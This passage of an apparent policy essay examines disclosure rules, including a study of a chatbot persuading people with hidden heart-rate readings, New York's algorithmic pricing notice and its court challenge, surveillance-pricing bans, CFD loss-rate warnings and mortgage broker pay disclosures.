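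While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points. After disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points and no longer statistically significant.

People's beliefs followed a different pattern from their ratings of the chatbot. Across all four conversations, their views shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing than without, again on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point towards that side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. This effect did not clearly shrink after disclosure, though a study of 24 people could easily have missed a change.

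On a 100-point scale, the extra shift would be about 9.5 points, far more than the fraction of a point that facts such as age and party added in the large British experiments. But the 9.5-point estimate has a confidence interval of about 1 to 18 points, so the true gain may be small here too.

The order of the conversations means we can't conclude that telling people about the sensing removed most of its advantage in the ratings. People can't forget a disclosure once they have heard it, so the two conversations without it always came first. By the third conversation, participants had also argued with the chatbot twice, moved on to new topics and perhaps grown tired of its style. Any of these could have lowered the ratings or narrowed the gap.

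Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at the timing. Ratings dropped by an estimated 1.57 points at disclosure, rather than sliding gradually over the session. That makes slow fatigue a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out everything else that differed between the two halves of the session. A better experiment would tell a random half of the participants before their first conversation and the others only at the end.

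The 1.42-point difference is more reliable, because the order of sensing on and off varied between participants before the disclosure. But the readings themselves may not have made the chatbot more persuasive. Turning sensing on also added instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt to it. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, so participants may simply have found a more assertive style convincing. Testing the chatbot with the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would help show whether the readings mattered.

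One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". That is understandable, since the chatbot received no readings in one of the two later conversations. In the EU, the AI Act would probably require a system like this to tell people that emotion recognition is in use, but that notice alone could leave them just as puzzled. Wei and colleagues recommend a constant on-screen indicator of when a chatbot is using such data, and an off switch that removes both the readings and the instructions to adapt to them.

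### Inferences that nobody writes down

The drivers' association chose its audience before its advert ran, and Dun & Bradstreet had a score on file, but a language model can form its most useful inference during a conversation. Suppose a customer tells the phone company's chatbot, "I'll have to ask my husband, he's handled the bills since I lost my job." The model could infer that she is married, short of money and unlikely to decide alone, and it could change its sales pitch in the next reply. The company never asked for this information, and it may not appear in any database.

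A notice shown before the conversation can name only the kind of input, such as "what you type here", which is accurate but covers everything from a postcode to a bereavement. Wei and colleagues also favour describing how data flows over showing the system's guess about a person, because the guess is uncertain.

The company could instead have the model write down what it infers at each turn and show the list to the customer. The chatbot in the headset study already produced labels for each person's state and the tone it would use. But such a list may be incomplete, and the items on it may not be the ones that shaped the reply. The model may also describe a person correctly and then make poor use of that description, as in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

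The Court's idea of changing one piece of data to see whether the result changes may work better. An auditor could replay the customer's conversation without the mention of her lost job and check whether the chatbot still recommended the same contract. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor would have to replay both versions many times and compare how often each one led to that recommendation. The method would also miss any inference that the auditor didn't think to test, and the customer would get the answer only after she had signed. It is therefore more useful for an investigation by a regulator or a court than for an on-screen notice, and it works only if the company has kept the conversation, the chatbot's instructions and the version of the model that she talked to.

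## New York's notice on personalised prices

New York's profiling notice is much shorter than the one the EU requires for political adverts. Since 10 November 2025, most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A federal judge has upheld the requirement, and retailers have appealed. The state legislature has voted to ban most pricing of this kind.

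### When a price needs the notice

The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act prescribes the wording of the notice and limits where businesses can put it. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, as published by Public.Law, the sentence must appear at or near the price, in the same medium and at the same time, in lettering that an average consumer can easily see, so a line in a privacy policy would not comply. *Your Data, Your Price*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer, mentions food delivery apps as a place where New Yorkers may have seen the notice.

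The Act covers many ordinary sales practices. It defines an algorithm as any automated process that follows a set of rules, and personal data as any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. A model that uses years of purchases to estimate what each customer would pay therefore needs the notice. A rule that discounts a pair of shoes for anyone who has left them in an online shopping cart also needs it, according to the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), a court filing by the world's largest retail trade association.

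Insurers are exempt, as are banks and other financial firms that already fall under certain federal or state rules. Ride-hailing companies don't have to give the notice when they use a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from distance and time. Businesses also don't have to give it when they offer an existing subscriber less than the price in their contract.

A phone company's sales chatbot would therefore need the notice if it quoted a new customer a personalised price, but not if it offered a discount to a subscriber who was threatening to leave. It also would not need the notice if it charged everyone the same prices and used what people typed only to steer them towards a more expensive contract.

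Steering is easy to confuse with personalised pricing. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) gives the example of hotel bookers who paid more because they used a Mac. It cites a 2012 BBC report about the travel site Orbitz, but Orbitz had shown Mac users more expensive hotels rather than raising the price of the same room. A site that steered customers this way in New York today could leave the notice off.

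Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. She must first send a letter that names the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. A business that ignored the Act until then pays no penalty under it if it meets the deadline. If it doesn't, she can ask a court to order it to comply, which doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed. The court can also impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

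Customers will struggle to tell when a required notice is missing, because a page without one looks the same whether the price is uniform or the business is breaking the law. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises them to look for differing prices and keep screenshots. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a successful test in which a reporter changed a browser's location and found the same New York hotel rooms cheaper for customers in Phoenix than for those in San Francisco. Two quotes can also differ because the price changed between requests, so a careful tester would request both at the same moment and repeat the comparison many times.

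### Two shoppers and one sentence

Suppose an online shop sells a backpack to most customers for $60. The figures and shoppers here are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the screen | $54 | $66 |
| Data behind the price | She left the backpack in her cart last week | He lives in a district where few people compare prices |
| Difference from most customers | $6 less | $6 more |
| Notice on the screen | The required sentence | The same sentence |

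Neither shopper learns which data the shop used, which way the price moved or by how much. If both treat the notice as a warning and buy the backpack elsewhere for $60, Ben saves $6 and Ana loses $6. If both ignore it, Ben pays $6 more than he needed to. The notice gives them a reason to compare prices, which would help either one, but Ana may give up her discount without finding out she had one.

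Even people who study these cases can be wrong about whether a price went up or down. The Attorney General's brief describes customers of the retailer Target whose online prices rose when they browsed inside a store. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports the City Council's opposite example, in which a television cost $499 on Target's app inside the store and $599 in the car park. Both accounts cite the same television station's investigation, and New York's notice would have been true in either case.

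A more useful notice for Ben might read, "This price is $6 above what most customers pay. We used your location." The difficulty is deciding what to compare his price with. If the shop could choose the comparison, it might announce a list price of $80, which would make Ana's backpack 32.5% off and Ben's 17.5% off, and both shoppers would think they had got a good deal.

A regulator could instead require a comparison with the median price New Yorkers paid for the item over the past 30 days. The shop has those records and the Attorney General could check them. But prices also change with demand, so someone who shops on a busy Saturday might pay more than the median for reasons unrelated to their data.

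The notice could avoid this by comparing Ben's price with the one the same algorithm would have set at that moment without his data. This resembles the EU court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed a credit decision. The calculation is easy for a rule that takes 10% off abandoned carts. A model that sets every price from a customer's history may not have a sensible price for someone with no history, so the regulator might have to specify a stand-in, such as an average customer.

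### Can the state make a shop say it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them. The National Retail Federation sued on 2 July 2025, six days before the Act was due to take effect, and the state held off enforcement until the court ruled, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. In its original complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) called the sentence a misleading "government-scripted opinion".

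The outcome depends largely on which test the court applies. A law that restricts advertising must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. A law that makes a business add information usually faces an easier test, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome.

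Judge Jed Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), he reasons that the required sentence is always accurate because a shop has to display it only when an algorithm used personal data to set the price.

The retailers had cited a case from another appeals court, in which a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer was held misleading because ordinary readers would not have realised that "known" had a special legal meaning. Rakoff found no comparable word in New York's notice. He also rejected the argument that the notice forced shops to take sides in a public debate, since they remain free to tell customers that algorithmic pricing is good. He compared the notice with the calorie counts that New York City made chain restaurants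 print on their menus, which had passed the same test.

On appeal, the retailers argue that a literally true sentence can create two false impressions. Shoppers may think the shop used sensitive data, such as their income or health, when it used only a loyalty card. They may also think the shop raised the price when it lowered it. The federation also objects to the grammar, arguing that "was set by an algorithm" suggests that machines rather than people are in charge.

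The state replies that the retailers are guessing. According to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*, the state's lawyers find it hard to imagine shoppers concluding that a retailer had used their medical records to set the price of "grilling tools". They add that retailers are free to explain which data they use and how.

This is a good answer about sensitive data but a weaker one about whether the price was raised or lowered. The state defends the notice partly as a way for people to avoid "spending more money than other consumers", so it expects at least some readers to suspect a surcharge, and Ana would be wrong to suspect one.

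Neither side has shown how ordinary shoppers read the sentence, and the appeal is partly about whether anyone needs to. The retailers want to gather evidence before a court decides that the notice is factual. The state argues that judges can settle the question from the text of the law. It would be cheap to show the sentence to a few thousand New Yorkers and ask whether they thought their price had gone up or down, and their answers would be more informative than either side's guess.

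The retailers also cite research that algorithmic pricing lowers prices or benefits consumers overall, but the two studies their brief describes, on airlines and restaurant delivery, concern dynamic pricing in general. An airline can raise fares as a plane fills up without using personal data, and it would not have to give notice. The OECD report they cite is more relevant because it describes personalised pricing itself as typically good for competition and often good for consumers. Even if the practice benefits consumers on average, it can still cost an individual customer like Ben $6.

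The appeal is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the retailers, lists it as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). The same court has struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, as Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports. That decision is only a weak sign of how the court might rule on the notice, because sharing customer data is very different from displaying a sentence.

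### Whether more detail would be easier to defend

Stating the direction of the price change would answer the retailers' best argument, that the notice makes customers suspect a surcharge. For example, the notice could read "we lowered this price because you left the item in your cart". Naming the data used would similarly address the worry about health and income.

But the extra detail would create new grounds for a challenge. Rakoff could call the current sentence accurate without examining any shop's software, whereas the accuracy of "$6 above what most customers pay" depends on how the figure is calculated. A shop could argue that the method is misleading, that the notice takes up too much of a phone screen, or that it reveals a trade secret. Rakoff gave little weight to screen space because the current sentence did not prevent shops from speaking, but a paragraph under every item in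 a list of search results would be harder to justify.

A notice that adds only the direction and the type of data would probably be easier to defend than the current one, and a notice with an amount would be harder. The same reasoning applies to strength notices. Whether a company trained its chatbot to sell contracts is a matter of fact, but a figure for how well the chatbot sells depends on a test whose design the company can challenge. A regulator could defend that figure more easily if the notice also described the test.

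The *Zauderer* test may also become stricter. In *How Zauderer Wrongly Became Chevron For The First Amendment*, Broggi (2025) argues that courts now defer too readily to legislatures on compelled disclosures. Broggi is one of the Chamber of Commerce's lawyers in this appeal, so the argument is not neutral. If courts accepted it, lawmakers would need better evidence that people are being misled or harmed before requiring any of the fuller notices.

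Shops can already add detail to the notice, and those offering discounts have a reason to. Ana's shop could put "You save $6" beside the required sentence. If most shops did this for discounts, a notice without an explanation would suggest to Ben that he was paying a surcharge. This works only if Ben notices the missing explanation and shops don't invent an $80 list price to make every customer's price look like a discount.

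### What shoppers do with a price notice

Since May 2022, EU consumer rights rules have similarly required online sellers to tell customers, before they commit to buying, if automated decision-making was used to personalise the price. The law does not set the wording, and the seller need not disclose what data was used or whether, and by how much, the price was raised or lowered, so Ana and Ben would learn no more in Dublin than in New York. The duty does not apply to prices that merely follow demand. The rules also largely exclude passenger transport, including airline tickets, one of the products whose prices people most suspect are personalised.

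The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested this type of notice in a laboratory experiment published in 2021 and run in Ireland and Chile. Participants made simulated online purchases, some with a disclosure that the price was personalised. The disclosures had limited effects on whether people recognised and understood personalised pricing, and no significant effect on what they bought.

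This undercuts both the state's hope that shoppers will use the notice to protect themselves and the retailers' fear that customers will abandon their purchases, but it doesn't settle either question for New York. The experiment could have missed a small effect, which would still matter to a shop with millions of customers. People spending their own money might also react more strongly than people in a laboratory, though that reaction might fade after they had seen the notice many times.

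One advantage of a price notice over a warning about a persuasive chatbot is that the customer can easily act on it. Ben can open a private browser window or check another shop. A notice that suggested this, with a button showing the price for a customer the shop knows nothing about, might help him more than a longer explanation. The OECD experiment tested whether people respond to being told about personalised pricing, but not whether they would respond to being offered a way to avoid it.

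### From a notice to a ban

On 4 June 2026, less than seven months after the notice took effect, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act. It would ban the use of personal data to set individual prices, which opponents call surveillance pricing. According to a summary by the law firm Olshan, the act would still allow practices such as coupons, loyalty programmes, subscription pricing and standard promotions. It would also require businesses to disclose automated pricing that uses no personal data.

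Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 November, according to Smalley's report. She has until the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. She could also ask for changes, through a deal in which she signs it now and lawmakers amend it next year. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) counts at least five such deals among 61 other bills that reached her desk in November. She vetoed 21 of the 61, including one that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that AI-generated answers may be inaccurate.

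The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) urges the governor to use an amendment to restore consumers' right to sue, which legislators removed before the vote. Without that right, one public office would have to police personalised pricing in every shop in the state.

Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026. On 12 November, New York's City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban covering shops and websites, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* later urged him to sign the bill. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans, and those in Maryland and New Jersey focus on groceries.

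Business groups make much the same objection to the bans as to the notice. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, warned that the state's law could end some loyalty programmes and coupons. Most of these laws try to address this objection by exempting discounts, but that raises the problem of the $80 list price again. New York City's bill exempts only "bona fide" discounts that are legitimate and transparent, so an inspector looking at Ben's $66 backpack would have to decide what the real price was.

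New York's legislators voted for a ban before anyone could have learned much about how the notice affected prices, so the bans do not prove that disclosure failed. Supporters of the bans relied on other evidence. The City Council cited the Target investigation and a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act* (2026) links the state bill to the group's own investigation of price experiments at Instacart, a grocery delivery company.

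The notice could have supplied better evidence if it had shown whether personalisation raised or lowered the price. A researcher could count how often the notice appears to learn how common personalised prices are, but not how many people pay more because of them. A year after the notice took effect, Smalley still described public evidence of surveillance pricing as limited.

A more modest argument is that the notice helped prepare for the state's ban on surveillance pricing. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) describes the ban as building on the disclosure law, and the Attorney General who defends the notice in court also championed the ban. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) notes that businesses may need controls and records of their pricing inputs to know when the notice applies. They would need the same records to comply with a ban, and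 an investigator would need them to prove a violation.

The ban may be harder to defend in court than the notice. On 29 September 2026, another federal judge in New York, Valerie Caproni, temporarily blocked part of a state law that stopped landlords from setting rents on the advice of certain software. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, so the restriction had to pass intermediate scrutiny. Caproni thought it would probably fail, though she called the decision a close one. Devlin thinks the One Fair Price Act is open to the same argument, although a shop that charges Ben $66 is doing more than recommending a price. If courts struck down the ban but upheld the notice, lawmakers who wanted to help Ben would have to improve the notice's one sentence.

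## Loss rates that trading firms must publish

Ben can't learn from New York's notice how customers like him usually fare. Since August 2018, each European firm that sells contracts for difference, a risky kind of financial bet, has had to publish the percentage of its own retail (non-professional) clients who lose money. This outcome notice has been in force long enough to show some of its weaknesses.

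### A bet with the firm on the other side

A contract for difference (CFD) lets a client bet on the price of a share, a currency or gold without owning it. If the price moves in the direction she bet on, the firm pays her the difference, and if it moves the other way, she pays the firm. She puts down only a deposit, called margin. At leverage of 20:1, £1,000 is enough to bet £20,000 that gold will rise. A 2% rise would earn her £400, but a 5% fall would wipe out her deposit. UK firms used to offer leverage of up to 500:1, at which a 0.2% fall would wipe it out.

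The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found that the firm usually takes the other side of the bet, so a client's loss can be the firm's profit. European guidance republished by Better Regulation warns that this gives the firm a reason to act against the client's interests. A firm can also pass the risk on by placing an offsetting bet elsewhere, in which case it earns mainly from fees and the gap between its buying and selling prices. Clients can't easily tell whether their firm has passed the risk on.

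According to the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2018), about 78% of active retail accounts in the UK lost money, and clients lost £268 million in three months of 2017. Up to 48% of clients had failed firms' tests of whether the product was appropriate for them, but the firms accepted them after showing a standard risk warning.

### How firms calculate the figure

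The new warning came from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU. ESMA (2018) required a firm's website to state, for example, that "76% of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider", in lettering at least as large as most of the text around it. ESMA could impose these rules for only three months at a time, and it let them lapse on 31 July 2019 because most national regulators had adopted permanent ones (A&O Shearman, *EU Restrictions on Contracts for Difference Lifted*, 2019). The UK's permanent rules took effect the next day.

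Every three months, the firm adds up each account's profits and losses on CFDs over the previous 12 months, including bets that are still open, and subtracts all fees. An account with a total below zero has lost money. The clients below are invented.

| Client | Closed bets | Open bets | Fees | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +£300 | −£250 | £80 | −£30 | Lost |
| Emil | −£6,000 | None | £400 | −£6,400 | Lost |
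| Farah | +£150 | +£40 | £60 | +£130 | Did not lose |
| Goran | None | None | None | None | Left out |

With only these clients, the firm would publish 67%. Emil can't improve the figure by paying more money into his account, and a £500 loss by Farah on ordinary shares wouldn't change it. ESMA required new firms, which have no results to report, to state that between 74% and 89% of accounts lose money, a range taken from national regulators' studies.

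Dana's £30 loss and Emil's £6,400 loss count equally in the published rate. A firm where nine clients won £10 each and the tenth lost £10,000 would publish a loss rate of 10%. When the FCA consulted on its permanent rules, one respondent suggested that firms publish the average loss or the full spread of profits and losses. The FCA kept the single percentage, arguing in *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019) that the warning already gave people the key information.

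### No need to explain how the firm trades

A firm needs only its clients' accounts to calculate its loss rate. It doesn't have to reveal whether it passes on its risk, how it sets prices or what its salespeople say, although any of these will raise the loss rate if it causes enough accounts to lose money. A regulator can check the result by repeating the calculation, whereas a strength notice requires an experiment with a control group.

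However, the figure doesn't show why clients lost money. One respondent told the FCA that people would blame the firm for results that came from the market. Losses also depend on the client. Peshev (2021), in *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment*, studied clients of EU firms, more than 80% of whom lost money. Having little money in the account and betting a large share of it were among the biggest contributors to losses. A firm that attracts poorer clients may therefore publish a higher loss rate even if it treats them as well as other firms would.

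### People understood the warning

The FCA cites research in which the share of people who understood that they would probably lose money rose from 54% to 91.5% when they saw a standardised warning. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) ran a stricter test in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, comparing proposed warnings with existing ones. They showed UK internet users a social media advert and a web page for a fictional CFD, with either existing or proposed warnings. The proposed web page warning improved understanding more than the existing one on two of three measures. Changing the warning in the advert as well brought no further benefit.

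Short warnings can do harm. Mullett, Smart and Stewart's *Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby* (2018) reports ten experiments with adverts for financial products. In the last two, participants had to find the one product that suited a given set of needs, and they were 7% to 14% less likely to choose it when the adverts contained brief warnings. With warnings, they clicked on fewer adverts and so learned less about the products. The researchers suggest that similar warnings may also make products look alike. Labelling a warning as coming from the FCA reduced understanding, so an official badge on AI notices might do the same.

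Those adverts mostly carried general statements such as "Your capital is at risk", which investors often treat as "white noise", according to the FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*. A loss rate is more specific. But the FCA also describes CFD clients as overconfident, and such a client can read a loss rate of 76% and assume he is in the other 24%.

### Most of the savings came from other rules

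The warning was one of five measures that took effect together, so the fall in clients' losses afterwards doesn't show that the warning worked. The FCA estimated each measure's yearly benefit to UK clients.

| Measure | Estimated benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Leverage limits, from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies | £259 million to £443 million |
| Guarantee that clients can't lose more than is in their account | £6.4 million |
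| Automatic closing of bets when funds fall to half the required margin | Negligible, as many firms already did this |
| Loss-rate warning and ban on bonuses for trading | £1.6 million |

By these estimates, the warning and the bonus ban together account for less than 1% of the total. But the £1.6 million is a forecast from a 2016 consultation, so it doesn't show what effect the warning actually had.

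The evidence on leverage is better, because one UK firm had lowered its limits voluntarily. Trading volume there fell by 28%, while clients' results per pound traded barely changed, so they lost less because they traded less. After ESMA's measures, retail trading volume at UK firms fell by 75%, or by 41% including clients who had switched to professional status. The warning may explain part of the difference between 28% and 41%, but so may calmer markets or the other measures. The FCA adds that traders may interpret an official leverage limit as a warning.

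The published loss rates did not show this improvement because they count losing accounts, not the amounts lost. UK retail clients lost £77 million less between August and October 2018 than in the same months of 2017, yet one firm told the FCA that its percentage of losing accounts had not changed. If the limits had made Emil bet half as much, he would have lost £3,200 instead of £6,400 and still counted as one losing account. Across the EU, the share of profitable accounts fell slightly in the first month, so anyone looking only at the loss rate would have concluded that the reform had failed. ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018) attributes the fall mainly to the soaring cryptocurrency prices of August 2017, which had improved the earlier results.

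### Choosing between 68% and 81%

Years later, most clients still lose money. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives loss rates of around 68% at IG and CMC Markets, 76% at Plus500 and over 81% at Swissquote. Peshev's results suggest that some of this gap may reflect who the clients are, which would make it less useful for choosing a firm than it looks. If every firm's figure is around three in four, readers will mostly learn about the product rather than the firm.

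The FCA rejected a single industry-wide figure, partly because separate figures for each firm might encourage firms to compete. But someone deciding whether to trade CFDs at all needs a different comparison, such as the share of people who lost money in an ordinary share fund over the same 12 months. In 2023, Spain's regulator went beyond warnings and proposed a ban on advertising and sponsorship for CFDs, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Opinion on Spanish CNMV Product Intervention Measures for CFDs* (2023).

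### Clients who no longer count

The five measures protect only retail clients, so a firm can avoid them by getting a retail client reclassified as professional. Clients with enough expertise may request professional status in writing. ESMA (2019) found firms advertising this option to retail clients and listed slogans it would treat as improper, such as "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro". Other firms invited clients to move their accounts to a sister company outside the EU. ESMA's examples include automatically redirecting people who had typed in the EU website's address.

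After June 2025, the FCA warned that firms were using high-pressure techniques to get clients to claim professional status and were still redirecting others abroad.

These offers promise higher leverage, so firms are probably trying to escape the leverage limits more than the warning. But reclassification also distorts the loss rate, because a client who becomes a professional is no longer counted. If Emil switched, the firm in the example would publish 50% instead of 67%, even though its clients' losses would be the same.

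A company with a sales chatbot could evade a disclosure rule in similar ways. It could register self-employed customers as businesses, send people to a foreign affiliate's chatbot, or have a human employee take over for the last minute and record the sale as the employee's. A law could prevent this by counting every consumer who used the chatbot before buying, whoever closed the sale and whichever company in the group recorded it.

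### A loss rate for a sales chatbot

Suppose 10,000 people bought the phone company's 24-month plan last year at individually negotiated prices. The figures are invented. Of these customers, 4,000 bargained with the chatbot and 6,000 with human staff. The median price was £30 a month, and 2,600 of the chatbot's customers paid more than that. The notice could read:

"In the past year, 65 in 100 customers who agreed a price with this AI system paid more than £30 a month, the median price for this plan, compared with 40 in 100 of our other customers."

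Without the second sentence, the first could mislead, because no more than half of all customers can pay more than the median. If the chatbot had handled 9,500 of the 10,000 sales, its figure could not exceed 53 in 100, however badly it overcharged people. Once most customers buy through the chatbot, its prices have to be compared with something other than the company's own median, such as the median across rival sellers or the price paid by a small, randomly chosen group of customers who get a fixed offer instead of the chatbot. A random group would also be similar to the chatbot's customers, whereas people who visit a shop might be in less of a hurry. The regulator would have to stop the company from setting the fixed offer artificially high.

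The CFD rules are a good guide to the remaining choices.

| Choice | CFD warning | Chatbot notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Retail accounts with an open CFD during the period | Consumers who used the chatbot and bought the plan |
| What counts as losing | Total below zero | Paying more than the median |
| Costs to include | All fees and commissions | Set-up fees, insurance and other extras |
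| Size of the loss | Not shown | Average overpayment, such as £4 a month or £96 over the contract |
| Period | 12 months, recalculated every three | Three months |

The shorter period matters because a company can replace its chatbot overnight. Suppose a new model, installed on 1 October, raises the share of buyers who overpay from 50% to 80%. If sales are steady, a 12-month figure calculated at the end of December would be 57.5%, while a three-month figure would be 80%. With about 1,000 chatbot sales per quarter, the three-month figure would have a margin of error of about three points.

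An auditor would need the date, plan, full price and sales channel of each purchase, and could check a random sample against customers' bills. The auditor could confirm who had used the chatbot from its logs, but wouldn't need its instructions or training records. Calculating a median across rival sellers would take more work, because a regulator would have to collect prices from all of them. The FCA decided that gathering industry-wide CFD data every quarter would be an inefficient use of its resources. One-off goods, like the broken folding bike in Project Deal, may have no median price.

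### When nobody can say who lost

Even in finance, a loss rate doesn't suit every product. The FCA doubted that it would be appropriate for futures (agreements to buy or sell something later at a price set now) if customers use them mainly to protect themselves. An importer who fixes an exchange rate may lose on the contract but save as much on her next shipment. A loss rate would still count her as having lost money, even though the contract protected her in the way insurance protects a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down.

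Losses from political persuasion are even harder to measure. A driver who drops her opposition to a congestion charge after talking to a campaign's chatbot has no account balance to check and no median opinion she ought to hold. A tester could count how many people changed their minds, but that would measure how persuasive the chatbot was, not whether they lost anything. Asking them a month later whether they were glad would not help much, since people who still held the new view would naturally approve of it. The charge might cost the driver €400 a year, but she may have decided that cleaner air was worth it. A regulator who counted her change of mind as a loss would be taking a side on the charge.

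## Telling borrowers and clients what their adviser earns

When nobody can calculate what bad advice cost someone, regulators often require advisers to disclose what they stand to gain from their advice. This is close to an intent notice because it shows which way the adviser leans. Researchers have tested such notices with mortgages, jars of coins and house prices, and in several experiments people who received the notice did worse than those who didn't.

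### A commission that made the cheaper loan look dearer

American mortgage brokers arrange loans that other companies fund. In the early 2000s, a lender would pay the broker extra if the borrower accepted an interest rate above the lender's standard one. The broker could use this payment to reduce the borrower's up-front fees, or keep it. The US housing department suspected that many brokers kept the money, and in 2002 it proposed making them disclose the payment. A bank that lent its own money earned a similar premium from a high rate, but would not have had to disclose it.

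Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, tested the idea in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They recruited 517 people in eight shopping malls, nearly all of whom had taken out a mortgage before. Each person saw the costs of two invented loans and said which would cost less and which they would choose. The loans had the same size, interest rate and monthly payment, and differed only in their upfront charges.

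| | Loan G (from a broker) | Loan R (from a direct lender) |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Lender's payment, credited to the borrower | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Net origination charge | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,200 | $2,500 |

Participants knew the loans only by their letters. Two control groups saw the net charge without the two lines above it, and about 90% correctly named Loan G as cheaper. Three other groups saw the broker's payment, each in a different wording or layout, and 63% to 72% of each group did so. At most 3% of each control group chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of each of the other groups.

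When a second pair of loans cost exactly the same, at least 95% of each control group noticed that they did, compared with about half of those who saw the broker's payment. Around 60% of the people who saw the payment chose one loan over the other, and most of those who chose one picked the direct lender's.

Every form showed the correct total, so a borrower who looked only at that figure would have made no mistake. The disclosure probably caused mistakes by putting $4,300 beside $1,500.

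Two features of the experiment made the disclosure look worse. First, Lacko and Pappalardo simplified the forms so that people would notice the broker's payment, which fewer borrowers would read on a full form. Second, the broker's loan was never the more expensive one. If it had been, people put off by the large payment would have picked the right loan for the wrong reason. The results show that borrowers avoid the seller who has to disclose, which costs them money only when that seller has the better offer.

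This bias could easily affect AI sellers. Suppose the phone company's chatbot must tell customers that the company earns £40 on each contract it sells, while the shop staff sell the same contract for £2 a month more and disclose nothing. Some customers would go to the shop and pay more. A law that applies only to AI systems creates this imbalance, so lawmakers would do better to require the same disclosure from every sales channel.

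### Better forms and the same shopping habits

FTC staff had argued that borrowers need to know a loan's cost more than they need to know the broker's earnings. Lacko and Pappalardo later designed a form from scratch on that principle, with all the key costs on the first of its three pages, and tested it in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). They gave 819 recent borrowers either this prototype or the existing forms and asked them up to 25 questions about two loans.

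People using the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for people using the prototype. Nearly nine in ten could not find the total up-front charges on the existing forms, and the prototype raised the share who could by 66 percentage points. It helped borrowers with weak credit about as much as others. But 30% of people overlooked a large lump sum due at the end of the loan, whichever form they used.

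The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over this work, got a similar result with its own forms. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports a test on 858 people, who answered 59.3% of questions correctly with the old forms and 76.2% with the new ones. The gain was larger, 24 points, on questions that required comparing two loans.

Lenders have had to use the new forms since October 2015. The CFPB's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020) found that borrowers who took out mortgages after that date were more likely than earlier borrowers to call their forms easy to understand, though loan officers thought customers found them harder to understand. The later borrowers were also more likely to have applied to more than one lender, but most still applied to only one. The borrower survey can't show that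 the forms caused either change.

Timing may partly explain the disappointment. The form that estimates the loan's costs arrives after the borrower has applied, when many people have already settled on a lender. A notice that the phone company shows at checkout would also come too late.

Congress dealt with brokers' pay more directly in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which barred lenders from paying brokers more for putting borrowers into higher-rate loans. The CFPB (2013) issued its own rules on loan originators' pay.

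### The jar of coins

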